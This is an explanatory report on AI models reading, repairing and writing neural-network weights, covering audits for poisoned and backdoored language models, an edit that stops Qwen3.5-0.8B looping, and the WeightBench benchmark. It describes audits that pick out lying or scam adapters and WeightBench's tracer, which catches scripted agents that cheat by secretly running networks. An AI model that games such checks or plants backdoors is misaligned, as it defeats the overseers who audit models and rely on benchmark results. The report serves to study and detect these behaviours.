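None of these tests measures how often Astra would flag a harmless model as bad. The instructions always specified that one of the two options was bad, so Astra could succeed by choosing the stranger one. A real auditor usually has only one model and doesn't know in advance whether it is bad.

Astra accused the harmless adapter in 9 of the 32 persona runs, or 28%. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 models one at a time, ten of them malicious, and misjudges that same share of harmless and malicious models alike. The auditor would catch seven malicious models and accuse 278 harmless ones, so one accusation in 40 would be correct. Astra's error rate on single models could be higher or lower than 28%. To find out, researchers would have to include cases with nothing to find and let Astra answer "neither".

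### Networks trained to read weights

Other researchers collect many networks whose properties they already know and train a separate network to predict those properties from the weights. In *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, Atkinson (2024) calls this separate network a meta-model. Atkinson argues that a network's weights and design fully determine what it does, so it should be possible to learn how to interpret a network from its weights. Much of the earlier work had tried to recover training settings or predict how well a network would perform.

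The field has since grown large enough for a survey, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Marasini and colleagues say it covers understanding weights, finding compact representations of them, and generating new ones.

Trained readers can deal with the order of hidden units in a way that a language model reading text cannot. A text-based reader sees a different prompt for each of the equivalent orderings, but researchers can build a reader that ignores the order from the start. For a network with one hidden layer, a simple version is

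prediction = g(h(u₁) + h(u₂) + … + hₙ), with hₙ = h(uₙ),

where uₖ is the list of all the weights entering and leaving hidden unit k, along with its bias, and g and h are functions that the reader learns. A sum is the same in any order, so every ordering gives the same prediction. Deep Weight-Space Networks and Neural Functional Networks, both from 2023, apply this principle to networks with more layers.

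Such a reader takes in the weights as numbers, so it doesn't need five tokens for each one. It can learn faint statistical patterns from thousands of examples, including some that nobody has described in words. Researchers can also test it on networks it hasn't seen, half of them harmless, and measure how often it raises a false alarm, a figure missing from Astra's audits.

To build a weight reader this way, someone has to train or gather many networks and label each one correctly. A reader that learned from one kind of network may not work on another. It also detects only what it was trained to detect, so a reader trained on one style of poisoning probably won't flag a model that lies.

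Some recent systems combine the two approaches by training a language model to read weights. Weight Oracles, for example, learned to simulate small networks through progressively harder exercises. Ahmed also describes Diff Interpretation Tuning, which trains an adapter to describe in words how extra training has changed a model. Astra couldn't give that kind of description for the lying and scamming adapters. Ahmed warns against treating such results as evidence about general-purpose models, since a model trained for the task may succeed where one without that training would not.

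A general-purpose model has the advantage on questions that no specialised reader has been trained to answer. Astra recognised the Whac-A-Mole network, whereas a reader trained only to choose among Breakout, Pong, Pac-Man and Freeway would have had to pick one of those four.

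## Can weights be changed as well as read, and does that take a frontier model?

Willison asked Qwen 3.8 27B only to read weights, so his laptop test is no evidence that the model can usefully change them. In Experiment 8, the MIT result that drew the most attention, Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to change the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B to make it better at mathematics, without gradient descent. Astra had Python and 50 forward passes, which is why Honnibal objected to grouping this experiment with the reading of raw weights. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

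### What was wrong with Qwen3.5-0.8B

The small model was better at mathematics than its score suggested, but it rarely finished an answer. When it reasons at length, it tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens, which its developers warn about. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers reached the 32,768-token limit before the edit, compared with 33.1% afterward.

When Kundu reran the unedited model, every answer it finished was correct, so its low score reflected how rarely it finished. The edited model finishes about 67% of its answers. If all its correct answers are among those, about 72% of its finished answers are correct.

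The edit also raised scores on other benchmarks, since loops can spoil any long answer. The score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 13.8% to 67.1%, and the score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, rose from 21.0% to 62.3%.

The MIT group also had Astra try to improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. The best MATH-500 score from four attempts with different budgets was 7.7%, up from 6.8%. The group accepts, as Maier notes, that the Qwen edit removed an obstacle without adding mathematical ability.

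The loops occur in the model's "thinking" mode, which is off by default, so leaving it off is a much simpler way to avoid them. According to Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026), the unedited model scored 44% to 52% on MATH-500 in an independent rerun with thinking off. With thinking on, the score depends heavily on temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its next token. In Kundu's tests, the unedited model scored 19.6% at a temperature of 1.0 and 7.8% at 0.6.

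The MIT comparison is still a fair test of whether Astra could find and repair a fault, because the settings were the same before and after. But it overstates what a user gains, since a user can leave thinking off. The big improvement also comes from a single search, and Astra's separate runs with 10 and 25 forward passes reached only 12.3% and 14.1%.

### The edit, step by step

Barry (2026) explains the edit in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* For each token, Qwen3.5-0.8B carries a list of 1,024 numbers from layer to layer, and every layer adds something to it. This running list is the residual stream. Astra wrote eight short texts in four pairs. One text in each pair contains productive reasoning, while the other covers the same ground but gets stuck repeating itself. Astra then gave them to the model and noted the residual stream at one layer. If m₁ is the average over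 the looping texts and m₀ the average over the productive ones, the loop direction is

u = (m₁ − m₀) / ‖m₁ − m₀‖.

Dividing by the length of the difference gives u a length of 1.

Each layer contains a small network of its own, called an MLP, which ends in a matrix with 3,584 columns. For each token, the MLP works out one activation h for every column w, and adds

h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + h₃₅₈₄w₃₅₈₄

to the residual stream. To find how far a column points along the loop direction, one multiplies the matching entries of u and w and adds up the products. The result, uᵀw, is how strongly the column pushes the model towards looping for each unit of activation. Astra changed the columns by the rule

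w → w − α(uᵀw)u,

where α sets the strength of the edit.

Real columns have 1,024 entries, but this invented example uses three. Let u = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and w = (2, 1, 3). Then uᵀw = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. With α = 1, the rule subtracts 2u, which is (1.2, 1.6, 0). With α = 6, it subtracts 12u, which is (7.2, 9.6, 0).

| α | Column after the edit | Push along u |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edit) | (2, 1, 3) | 2 |
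| 1 | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 |
| 6 | (−5.2, −8.6, 3) | −10 |

At α = 1 the column no longer pushes towards looping. At α = 6 it pushes away from looping, five times as hard as it originally pushed towards it. The third entry stays the same because u is zero there, and in general the edit doesn't change any component at right angles to u.

Astra found its settings by trying them on batches of practice problems, on which the unedited model scored about 9%:

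| Columns edited in layers 15 and 19 | α | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,584 in each layer | 1 | 33% |
| All 3,584 in each layer | 2 | 43% |
| All 3,584 in each layer | 3 | 48% |
| 64 in each layer | 6 | 55% |

With a random direction in place of u, the score was only 12.5%, so the gain depends on u and not just on disturbing the model. For the final edit, Astra chose from each of the two layers the 64 columns that contributed most to u on looping text. Each column has 1,024 entries, for a total of 131,072 weights.

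### The same repair without Astra's search

Barry found in the logs that Astra took 15 minutes to find u and about eight hours to decide which columns to change and by how much. He recognised the second task as a linear program, a problem of minimising a quantity under linear constraints, which standard software can solve.

The whole edit comes down to u and one number per column, v = −α(uᵀw). For a token with activations h, it adds (v·h)u to the residual stream, where v·h is the sum of each column's v times its activation. A good v should push hard on looping tokens and barely touch productive ones. Barry therefore asked for the v that minimises |v₁| + |v₂| + … subject to

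- v·h ≤ −δ on looping tokens, so that each gets a push of at least δ away from the loop direction
- |v·h| ≤ ε on productive tokens, so that none gets a push of more than ε.

No v met every constraint on the real data, so Barry let his program break them at a penalty. Minimising the sum of absolute values tends to set most entries to exactly zero, so the program picks the columns as well as the amounts. He kept eight columns per layer and solved again. Each solution took about a minute on his own solver.

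He tested two versions, one using Astra's u and the other using a direction computed from Qwen's own answers. The second version used a simple repetition detector to label tokens as looping or productive, and needed no language model to write example texts.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | Weights changed | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% |
| Astra's edit | 130,188 | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% |
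| Linear program, Astra's direction | 16,291 | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% |
| Linear program, detector's direction | 16,271 | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% |

The linear program changed an eighth as many weights as Astra's edit, matched it on mathematics and came within about two points of it on IFEval. The version that used the detector's direction scored only about three points below Astra's edit on each mathematics test. Barry replaced the slow part of Astra's search, but both versions still used Astra's choice of layers 15 and 19, and he knew from the start that a loop direction existed.

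Wang and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego, object that the edit is a special case of activation steering, and the same algebra supports them. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding some amount of a chosen direction to its internal signals. An edited layer likewise adds u to the residual stream, in an amount v·h that depends linearly on the current activations. Wang and colleagues then kept Astra's direction but trained a "sensing vector" to set the amount, and it worked better than the one Astra chose.

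They do credit Astra with one good decision, using short invented texts, which gave a substantially more effective direction than Qwen's real answers did. The difference is smaller in Barry's results, where Astra's texts did about four points better on each mathematics test and slightly worse on IFEval. Perhaps the linear program made up for a poorer direction with better amounts.

Goedecke sees nothing superhuman in the edit and says he would have tried the same approach: write texts that loop and texts that don't, take the difference, and trim the weights that contribute most. That is easier to say after reading the solution, but Wang and colleagues also call the procedure a standard recipe. Goedecke wrongly says the looping starts after 32,000 tokens. The loops start earlier and use up the token limit.

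He compares editing weights to altering a compiled program by hand, which is impressive, but programmers do better to change the source code and recompile it. The equivalent for a neural network is ordinary training. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) supports him on this fault, reporting that tiny edits found with gradients also stop the loops. The computing for the whole study cost about $49.

### A different repair by Claude

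Astra's prompt named looping as a possible problem. Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same task without that hint, and in all three runs Claude noticed the loops in its first batch of practice answers. It repaired them in a different place.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before choosing a token partly at random. In the best run, Claude edited the final scaling weights so that every score shrank to 0.68 of its value. At a temperature of 0.6, this has the same effect as raising the temperature to 0.6/0.68, or about 0.88. Claude also made the model less likely to write "Wait", the word that kept recurring in the loops, and more likely to write the marker that ends its thinking. These edits changed 6,144 weights, about a twentieth as many as Astra changed, and raised the model's MATH-500 score from 6.7% to 58.1%.

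Kundu tested the change of scale alone and got 20.9%, so the temperature effect accounts for 28% of the gain and the changes to particular tokens account for the rest. Many programs for running language models let users set the temperature and make chosen tokens more or less likely, so someone could probably have gotten much of Claude's improvement with those settings, without editing any weights.

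Claude needed less practice than Astra, reaching 51.4% with 10 forward passes. But Kundu's practice tool also returned average activations from every layer, which Astra may not have had. Like Astra, Claude failed on Gemma 3 270M, where the score fell from 9.2% to 8.3%, a difference within the noise.

### How dependable is the search?

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, ran 16 more editing searches with Astra at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They allowed 50 requests per search and put the model's output layer, the site of Claude's repair, off limits. Three searches for a better score on MATH-500 all started from the same Qwen3.5-0.8B:

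| Search | Weights changed | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,023 | 29.45 points |
| Second | 1,037,572 | 5.00 points |
| Third | 1,981,083 | 27.30 points |

All three edits changed the same matrix in layer 23, yet the one that changed the fewest weights gained the most. A second search can evidently disappoint even when the first went well. In six of the 16 searches, Astra kept the original weights because it couldn't confirm that any edit helped.

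The first edit, made for mathematics, also raised the score on SciBench, a test of university-level science problems, by 20.10 points. An edit that Astra made specifically for SciBench raised it by 17.11. Fixing a shared fault such as looping explains this better than adding knowledge of each subject, which probably wouldn't have put the mathematics edit ahead on science.

Qwen3.5-9B, a larger model, had little to repair because it already scored 97.70% on MATH-500. Astra's best candidate edit raised the model's score on practice problems by almost 30 points but lowered its score on the real test by 0.35 points, and Astra discarded it. The edits Astra kept for this model raised its scores on other tests by 1.5 to 3 points.

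### Repairing a small network in one reply

Experiment 4 tested whether Astra could repair, without tools, the policy network that drives a simulated car. The car has to back up before it can jump a ramp, and the network had failed in all 256 attempts. Astra changed 3.5% of the weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. According to Kundu, the edit added a separate path through a few units in each layer. The path switches off once the car has cleared the ramp, and the trained network drives from there.

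Kundu's own version of the test used a car that must rock back and forth to get up a hill. All five of Claude's repairs worked in at least 99.9% of episodes, up from zero. The repairs use the textbook rule of pushing in whichever direction the car is already moving. Claude wrote this rule into a hidden unit that outputs tanh(1000v), where v is the car's velocity and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. The unit outputs almost exactly 1 at a velocity of 0.01 and almost exactly −1 at −0.01, so it works as a switch for the direction of travel.

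Claude also repaired a spacecraft that hovered and never landed. After its best edit, the craft landed between the flags in 85.6% of episodes. In nine of the ten repairs to the car and the spacecraft, Claude disconnected the trained units and put a known controller in their place. This kind of repair requires knowing the task and how to write a program as weights, but very little understanding of what the old network had learned.

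Neither model seems to have a fixed habit of patching a network or replacing it. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) cites another study, by Lehmann, in which Astra rebuilt the policy and Claude Opus 5.5 made small edits.

### Writing networks from nothing

In Experiment 5, Astra received the rules and source code of three simplified Atari games and a network of 20,486 weights, all set to zero. It had to supply the weights in one reply, without tools. The MIT group compared the scores with those of networks that it had trained itself with PPO:

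| Game | Astra's network | PPO, 100 million steps | PPO, 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 517.4 | 15.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | 53.1 | 5.6 | 88.9 |
| Asterix | 53.2 | 25.8 | 55.2 |

Astra beat the shorter training runs in all three games but the longer ones only in Breakout. Much of its lead in Breakout is probably because the networks it was compared with were weak. Goworek and colleagues point to a 2024 study in which a well-tuned PPO network scored about 679 on the same miniature Breakout, though the two setups may differ.

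The result is repeatable. In three new attempts at Breakout, Astra's networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Goworek and colleagues also invented two variants of the game, one with left and right swapped and one with the board upside down. Astra's ordinary Breakout network scored almost nothing on the variants, but the networks it wrote for them averaged 515, and it can't have copied those from its training data.

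A written network looks very different from a trained one. The MIT group's Breakout network has only 815 nonzero weights, and some are as large as 1,000, which makes the units act as switches. Maier describes Astra's work as designing a program and then compiling it into weights. For Breakout, the program calculates where the ball will land and moves the paddle there.

Goworek and colleagues checked this description by asking Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra to turn the network back into code. Each received the weights and the game's rules. They could analyse the numbers with Python but were told not to run the network. Within about six minutes, each had produced a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Both found two units that follow the ball's direction and four that predict its landing column, but no connection to the bricks.

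From trained networks, Astra recovered mostly the board layout and little of what happens in the later layers. It could read all of this network because there are few connections, each with a specific function. GPT-5.6 Sol also decompiled the network perfectly, although its own Breakout network scored only 14.

Experiment 6 applied the same approach to Go on a 9-by-9 board, with about 1.5 million weights and with Python. Astra built the network around ideas that any Go player learns early, such as counting the empty points next to a group of stones and noticing when a group is one move from capture. Its results improved with practice games:

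| Opponent | Astra's wins without practice | Astra's wins after 50 batches of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Two small PPO networks | 54–55% | 81–84% |
| PPO network of the same size, trained on 20.5 million games | 26–43% | 70–79% |

Maier complains that the MIT group never played the network against an established Go program, or against the same ideas written as ordinary code. Kundu shows why the opponent matters. With no practice, Claude's Go network beat a PPO network of equal size in 85% of games, but the PPO network was weak. A simple bot that captures when it can and otherwise plays nearly at random won 42% of its games against the PPO network.

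### When there is no program to write down

Recognising handwritten digits is easy for a trained network, but nobody can state the rules in a few lines. Goworek and colleagues asked Astra to write a digit classifier in one reply, without tools or images. Its three attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gives 82.0%, and training the same network gives 96.7%.

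Feedback helps a great deal. In *Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher*, Toumbourou (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a digit network with 5,994 weights and 50 attempts at writing code to set them. The rules barred Claude from fitting or searching for weights automatically. After each attempt, it saw the network's accuracy on 10,000 training images and which digits the network had confused. In three runs, the network reached 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2% accuracy on new images, about the same as after 50 steps of ordinary gradient training. Claude Opus 5.5 did considerably worse.

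Claude started with line detectors and hand-drawn templates, the methods researchers used before networks learned their own features. In the best run, its first attempt scored 71%. It spent 22 of the 50 steps taking measurements and eventually rebuilt the classifier from them. Claude set the weights according to how often a feature appeared with each digit, which is close to a simple form of statistical training. Its score was much better than Astra's, but Astra had no data to learn from, so the difference doesn't show that Fable 5.2 knows more about digits.

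### Where a strong model makes the difference

Goworek and colleagues also asked models to write their game strategies as Python programs, which separates knowing how to play from being able to write the weights. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its network scored about 31. Astra's networks score half to two-thirds as much as its programs. Qwen 3.8 27B averaged 129 with programs and less than 5 with networks, and the best of its 96 Breakout networks scored 41. Turning a strategy into weights in one reply takes a very strong model, and the ability is only months old.

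Repairing Qwen3.5-0.8B depends much more on a known method. Steering, a linear program, gradient training and a change of settings all reduce the looping, and none of them needs a frontier model. Astra picked a suitable method and carried it through with sensible controls in about ten hours, without human help. That is useful research work, but a person with Barry's or Goedecke's knowledge could do it too.

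Even for the games, a frontier model is necessary only because the model must, unusually, produce weights instead of a program. Every model that Goworek and colleagues tested scored higher with programs than with networks. Qwen 3.8 27B's Breakout programs averaged 129 points, five times the score of the MIT group's best PPO network. When someone does need a network, compilers such as Tracr, from 2023, can already turn programs written in a special language into weights.

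## How do open models compare with frontier models at these tasks?

The best open-weight model names the game networks almost as reliably as GPT-6 Astra, but no open model comes close to Astra at writing a network. Qwen 3.8 27B is the only tested open model known to fit on an ordinary laptop. It names the right game in fewer than half of its attempts, so its three correct answers in a row made it look much more reliable than it is.

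### The laptop prompts, 33 times each

Goworek and colleagues, who cite the laptop test, gave Qwen the same four prompts 33 times each. The prompts included Freeway, which Willison's laptop was still working on when he published.

| Game | Correct answers out of 33 | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 15 | 7 |
| Pac-Man | 14 | 6 |
| Freeway | 12 | 11 |
| Pong | 9 | 10 |

Qwen was right in 50 of 132 runs, or 38%. At these rates, the chance of naming Breakout, Pac-Man and Pong in one attempt each is 15/33 × 14/33 × 9/33, or about 5%, so Willison was probably lucky. His luck is less surprising because he tried the other two games only after Pac-Man had worked. Once Pac-Man is right, the chance of getting the other two right is about one in eight. His four-bit file may also perform differently from the copy in the larger test, though rounding a model's weights is more likely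 to hurt than to help.

Both tests indicate that Qwen gets some information from the weights, since it was right only 15% of the time when the weights were shuffled. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 repetitions.

Running each prompt 33 times and taking the most common answer would get Breakout and Pac-Man right, Freeway right by a single vote, and Pong wrong. The three completed laptop runs averaged 55 minutes, so 33 runs on the laptop would take about 30 hours per game.

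### Size does not decide who can read

Goworek and colleagues also tested three much larger open models:

| Model | Games, real weights | Games, shuffled weights | Shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 12 of 12 | At chance | 9 of 9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12 of 12 | At chance | 8 of 9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 11 of 12 | No figure | 4 of 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 of 12 | 2 of 12 | No figure |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 50 of 132 | 17 of 116 | No figure |

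DeepSeek V4 Pro is missing from the table because its score combines games and shapes. It was right in 11 of 28 cases with real weights and 4 of 14 with shuffled ones.

Kimi K3.1 Pro made only one mistake on the games. It took Pac-Man for Sokoban, which is understandable because Sokoban is also played in a maze, where the player pushes boxes around. It scored 4 of 9 on the shapes, recognising the circle network in all three runs, the triangle once and the square never. That result is much weaker than it looks, because a model that always answered "circle" would have scored 3 of 9.

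Kimi K3 is about a hundred times the size of Qwen 3.8 27B but hardly better at the games. It named Freeway in all three runs but each of the other games only once, and when it named Pac-Man, it described a version without a maze. If shuffling made no difference to Kimi K3, a gap as wide as 6 to 2 would still occur about one time in ten.

DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.7 trillion weights, is probably guessing. Given shuffled game networks, it answered "Pac-Man" seven times out of eight, with a median confidence of 80%. Qwen's stated confidence on the laptop was between 72% and 88%, so confidence in this range is weak evidence that a model has found anything in the weights.

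The gap between Qwen and Astra is clearer on the networks trained on new games. Astra found the nine holes of the Whac-A-Mole network in every run. Qwen, at its highest reasoning effort, found the three-by-three pattern in 3 of 10 runs. For the shooting game, Qwen worked out that the player stays on one row in 2 of 10 runs. None of its answers described any game accurately.

Qwen 3.8 27B is still the smallest model of known size with a reported success at naming these games. The failures of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro suggest that how a model is trained matters more here than how many weights it has.

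### Writing networks

Open models are further behind at writing weights. The table shows how well their game networks played, alongside the frontier models' averages. All the models had to produce the weights in one reply without tools.

| Model that wrote the network | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 457 | 26 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 112 | 0 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31 | 0.8 | 15 |
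| Claude Opus 5 | 31 | 0.4 | 19 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 19 to 68 | 1 to 2 | 9 to 42 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 to 12 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | Under 5 | Under 5 | Under 5 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro can write Python programs that play Breakout, and they average 439 points. It loses most of that score when it has to express the strategy as weights, but its networks are still about as good as the ones the MIT group trained with PPO, which scored 16 and 25.

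Astra is exceptional even among frontier models. Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero on Seaquest because it used up its output tokens on reasoning in all three runs and never wrote any weights. The same thing happened in two of its three Breakout runs, and the network it finished in the other run scored 336. An open model could therefore match Opus 5.5's average and still be much worse at writing weights.

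### Finding the poisoned model

Qwen did best on the easiest audit, which was to pick out the language model that had been poisoned throughout its training. Guessing would be right half the time on this audit.

| What the model had to find | Astra | Qwen 3.8 27B | Probability of Qwen's score by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 | 23 of 28 | 0.05% |
| Model poisoned at the end | 7 of 10 | 8 of 21 | 91% |
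| Adapter that lies or runs a scam | 23 of 32 | 14 of 32 | 81% |

Goworek and colleagues started 32 Qwen runs on the first task, and four reached the 300-turn limit without an answer. If those four count as failures, Qwen succeeded in 23 of 32 runs. Random guessing would do at least that well 1% of the time, so the result is solid evidence of some ability. Qwen may not be much worse than Astra on this task. Astra was right in 10 of 10 runs and Qwen in 23 of the 28 it answered, and that difference could be luck.

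On the second task, 11 of Qwen's 32 runs reached the limit, and the rest were no better than guessing. Neither Qwen nor Astra did better than chance at picking out the adapter with a backdoor. So Qwen can find the most obvious of these problems, and Astra can find one or two more.

### WeightBench

Marasini and colleagues built WeightBench to compare models across a much wider range of work. It has 42 tasks, on networks from control policies with 2,000 weights to language models with 7 billion. Agents may analyse the weights with numerical code, so the conditions are looser than in the laptop test. The tasks fall into five tracks:

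- **Reading**, 10 tasks. The agent says what a network was trained to do, or finds a particular part of it, without running it.
- **Repair**, 13 tasks. The agent fixes a fault such as looping, sycophancy or a failing control policy.
- **Impossible edits**, 5 tasks. The agent decides whether a requested change is possible at all.
- **Writing**, 6 tasks. Most start from weights that are all zero, and the agent has to produce a working network.
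- **Compression**, 8 tasks. The agent shrinks a network without any data to check the result on.

A submission's score runs from 0 to 1:

score = G × e^(−2.23D) × (1 − 0.1u) × (1 − 0.1c).

G is the gain on the task. For a repair, it is the improvement divided by the largest possible improvement. D is the damage to the network's other abilities, u is the size of the edit, and c is the share of the computing budget that the agent used. An agent that achieves 60% of the possible gain, causes a 10% loss elsewhere, makes an edit of size 0.5 and uses its whole budget scores 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.41. The last two factors together lower the score by at most 19%, so it depends mainly on how well the edit works and how much it damages other abilities.

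The amount of arithmetic an agent does is not a reliable sign that it has secretly run a network, because permitted analysis can involve more arithmetic than a forward pass. The software therefore traces the calculations and checks for the pattern of a forward pass, in which weights multiply activations, a nonlinear function follows, and more weights multiply the result. A run that triggers any of 28 warnings scores zero until a person reviews it. In a trial with scripted agents, the warnings caught 28 of 29 kinds of cheating, and none of the 90 honest runs triggered one.

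| Track | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1-sol | DeepSeek v4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.928 | 0.470 |
| Repair | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 of 13 tasks) | 0.187 |
| Impossible edits | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.260 | 0.181 |
| Writing | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.863 | 0.000 |
| Compression | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.220 | 0.238 |
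| Average of the tracks | 0.402 | 0.466 | 0.535 | No figure | 0.215 |
| Average without the looping tasks | 0.428 | 0.491 | 0.546 | 0.568 | 0.232 |

DeepSeek v4-flash is the only open-weight model here, and it has by far the lowest average. Part of the reason is that 13 of its 42 runs triggered a warning and nobody has reviewed them yet. If those runs had done as well as the others, its score would be roughly 0.31, which is still below Haiku's. It was limited to 80 turns per task, but so was GPT-6.1-sol, which did best.

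DeepSeek v4-flash scored about half as much as GPT-6.1-sol at reading and zero at writing. This pattern across tracks matches the game experiments. Similarly, among the Claude models, the small Haiku reads about as well as Sonnet, but writing scores differ clearly across all three sizes. DeepSeek v4-flash is only one fast, cheap model, so it doesn't represent open models well in general, and a test of Kimi K3.1 Pro could give quite different results.

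### What the frontier models could not do

Marasini and colleagues conclude that frontier agents are already good at reading small networks and at writing control policies that work. The agents still do badly at repairing language models, at shrinking them with no data to check against, and at recognising when a requested edit is impossible rather than just difficult.

The clearest of these failures is the last one, where agents had to work out from a model's weights whether it already had a skill. An edit can remove an obstacle to an existing skill, as it did when Qwen3.5-0.8B stopped looping, but it can't supply knowledge the model never learned. A model whose skill is blocked and a model that lacks the skill fail the same test, so the agent has to tell them apart by their weights. The Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 on every task of this kind, which is what random guessing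 would earn. The lower scores of the other two probably include runs that scored zero for breaking a rule or running out of turns.

In the repair track, when the broken network was a language model, no agent's fix worked nearly as well as one found with gradients. Opus scored above zero on three of the four looping tasks and Sonnet on one, while every other agent scored zero on all four. The published averages imply a mean of about 0.28 for Opus. Opus did far better at stopping the loops in Kundu's experiment. WeightBench's tighter limits and its penalty for damage to other abilities may explain some of the difference.

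The compression scores are so low and so close together that DeepSeek's narrow lead isn't meaningful. It isn't certain that anyone could do much better under the same rules. The reference solution uses just what the agent has in only 21 of the 42 tasks. The other reference solutions rely on extra help, such as gradients, so they prove that a good set of weights exists but not that an agent could find it by analysis.

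The results also leave out the strongest models. GPT-6 Astra isn't among the five, and the tests of Claude Fable 5.1 were unfinished. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 2026) found that a newer Astra could repair networks well when a repair was known to exist. An AI agent planted two or three bugs in each of 42 public networks with up to 230 million weights. A second agent then had 25 minutes and 50 forward passes to improve each network, and wasn't told that anything was wrong.

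The best frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, but most of the 19 frontier models recovered between 10% and 38%. They usually found the bugs, but often undid a correct edit because it had not yet raised the score, which can easily happen while a second bug remains. This result doesn't contradict WeightBench, because undoing damage is easier than improving a network that was never any better.

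More time also made a large difference, raising the score of Google's Gemini 4 Neon from 25% to 83% when it had two hours. A 25-minute limit would severely restrict a model on a laptop. At the Pac-Man run's speed of 15.7 tokens a second, Qwen would produce about 24,000 tokens in that time, roughly half of what it needed to name one game.

### What each answer costs

Qwen names Pac-Man correctly in 14 of 33 attempts, or once every 2.4 attempts on average. If every attempt matched the laptop run, which took 43,506 reasoning tokens and 46 minutes, a correct answer would take about 103,000 tokens and nearly two hours. Kimi K3.1 Pro named Breakout for Willison with 19,493 tokens in under ten minutes, and it also identified that game correctly in all three later runs. By this estimate, Qwen needs about five times as many tokens per correct answer, though the comparison is rough because it uses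 single timings on different games.

The audits take longer. A Qwen run that reached the turn limit had written about 150,000 tokens, which would take the laptop more than two and a half hours to generate, even if processing the input took no time.

Kimi K3.1 Pro's advantage requires much bigger computers. Unsloth lists the 2.4-trillion-weight version of Qwen3.8, which is similar in size to Kimi K3, at 4.9 terabytes uncompressed. The smallest compressed version, at about one bit per weight, still takes 397 gigabytes, about three times the memory of Willison's 128-gigabyte MacBook.

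Some server models can also run on a laptop, though slowly. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and a program can load those from disk as it needs them. Willison reported in March that someone had run Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion weights, on a 128-gigabyte laptop at about 1.7 tokens a second. At that speed, the 19,493 tokens of the Breakout answer would take over three hours, plus the time to process the prompt. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next falls between the server and laptop models, with 125 billion weights and a 72.5-gigabyte version, and would be a natural model to try next on the game prompts.

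### Three months behind, or a year

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the general gap by counting the days an open-weight model takes to match a proprietary model's score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and the American model Amazon Ergo was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a gap of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete. Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scores as well in cybersecurity as closed models did six to seven months earlier.

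Kimi K3.1 Pro's results on the game networks fit the shorter estimates. Claude Opus 5, released in July, named 28 of 29 networks correctly. Kimi K3.1 Pro was available by 3 November and named 11 of 12 games, so it was at most about four months behind. The networks it writes are about as good as those written by Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, also from July. Open models don't seem to be unusually weak at these tasks. The gap in scores is wide because frontier models improved so quickly. Their average Breakout network scored 31 points in July, and Astra's scored 457 in September.

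Qwen 3.8 27B is further behind. Its game networks score under 5 points, no better than those of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which came out in late 2025 and scored about 3.5 on Breakout. It reads weights better than Opus 4.5, which answered "Freeway" almost every time, but much worse than Opus 5. At its release in August, it was therefore between one and nine months behind the frontier at reading weights.

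Open models may catch up without anyone training them specifically to read weights. Goworek and colleagues suspect that the skill came from post-training, the further training that a lab gives a model after it has learned to predict text. Their best candidate for the cause is reinforcement learning on long coding tasks. They sent twelve short texts to several models and compared the token counts. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra had the same counts as one another, and so did Claude Opus 4.8, 5 and 5.5. A new base model often divides text differently, so each family probably kept its base model while its skill with weights improved. This evidence is indirect, because a lab can also keep the old way of dividing text when it trains a new base model.

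## What changes when a model on a laptop can read weights?

Qwen 3.8 27B reads the game networks less reliably than GPT-6 Astra or Kimi K3.1 Pro, but people can keep it on their own machines indefinitely. Having a local copy affects who can check the results, who sees the weights and who controls the ability to read them. It has much less to do with whether AI systems will soon improve one another.

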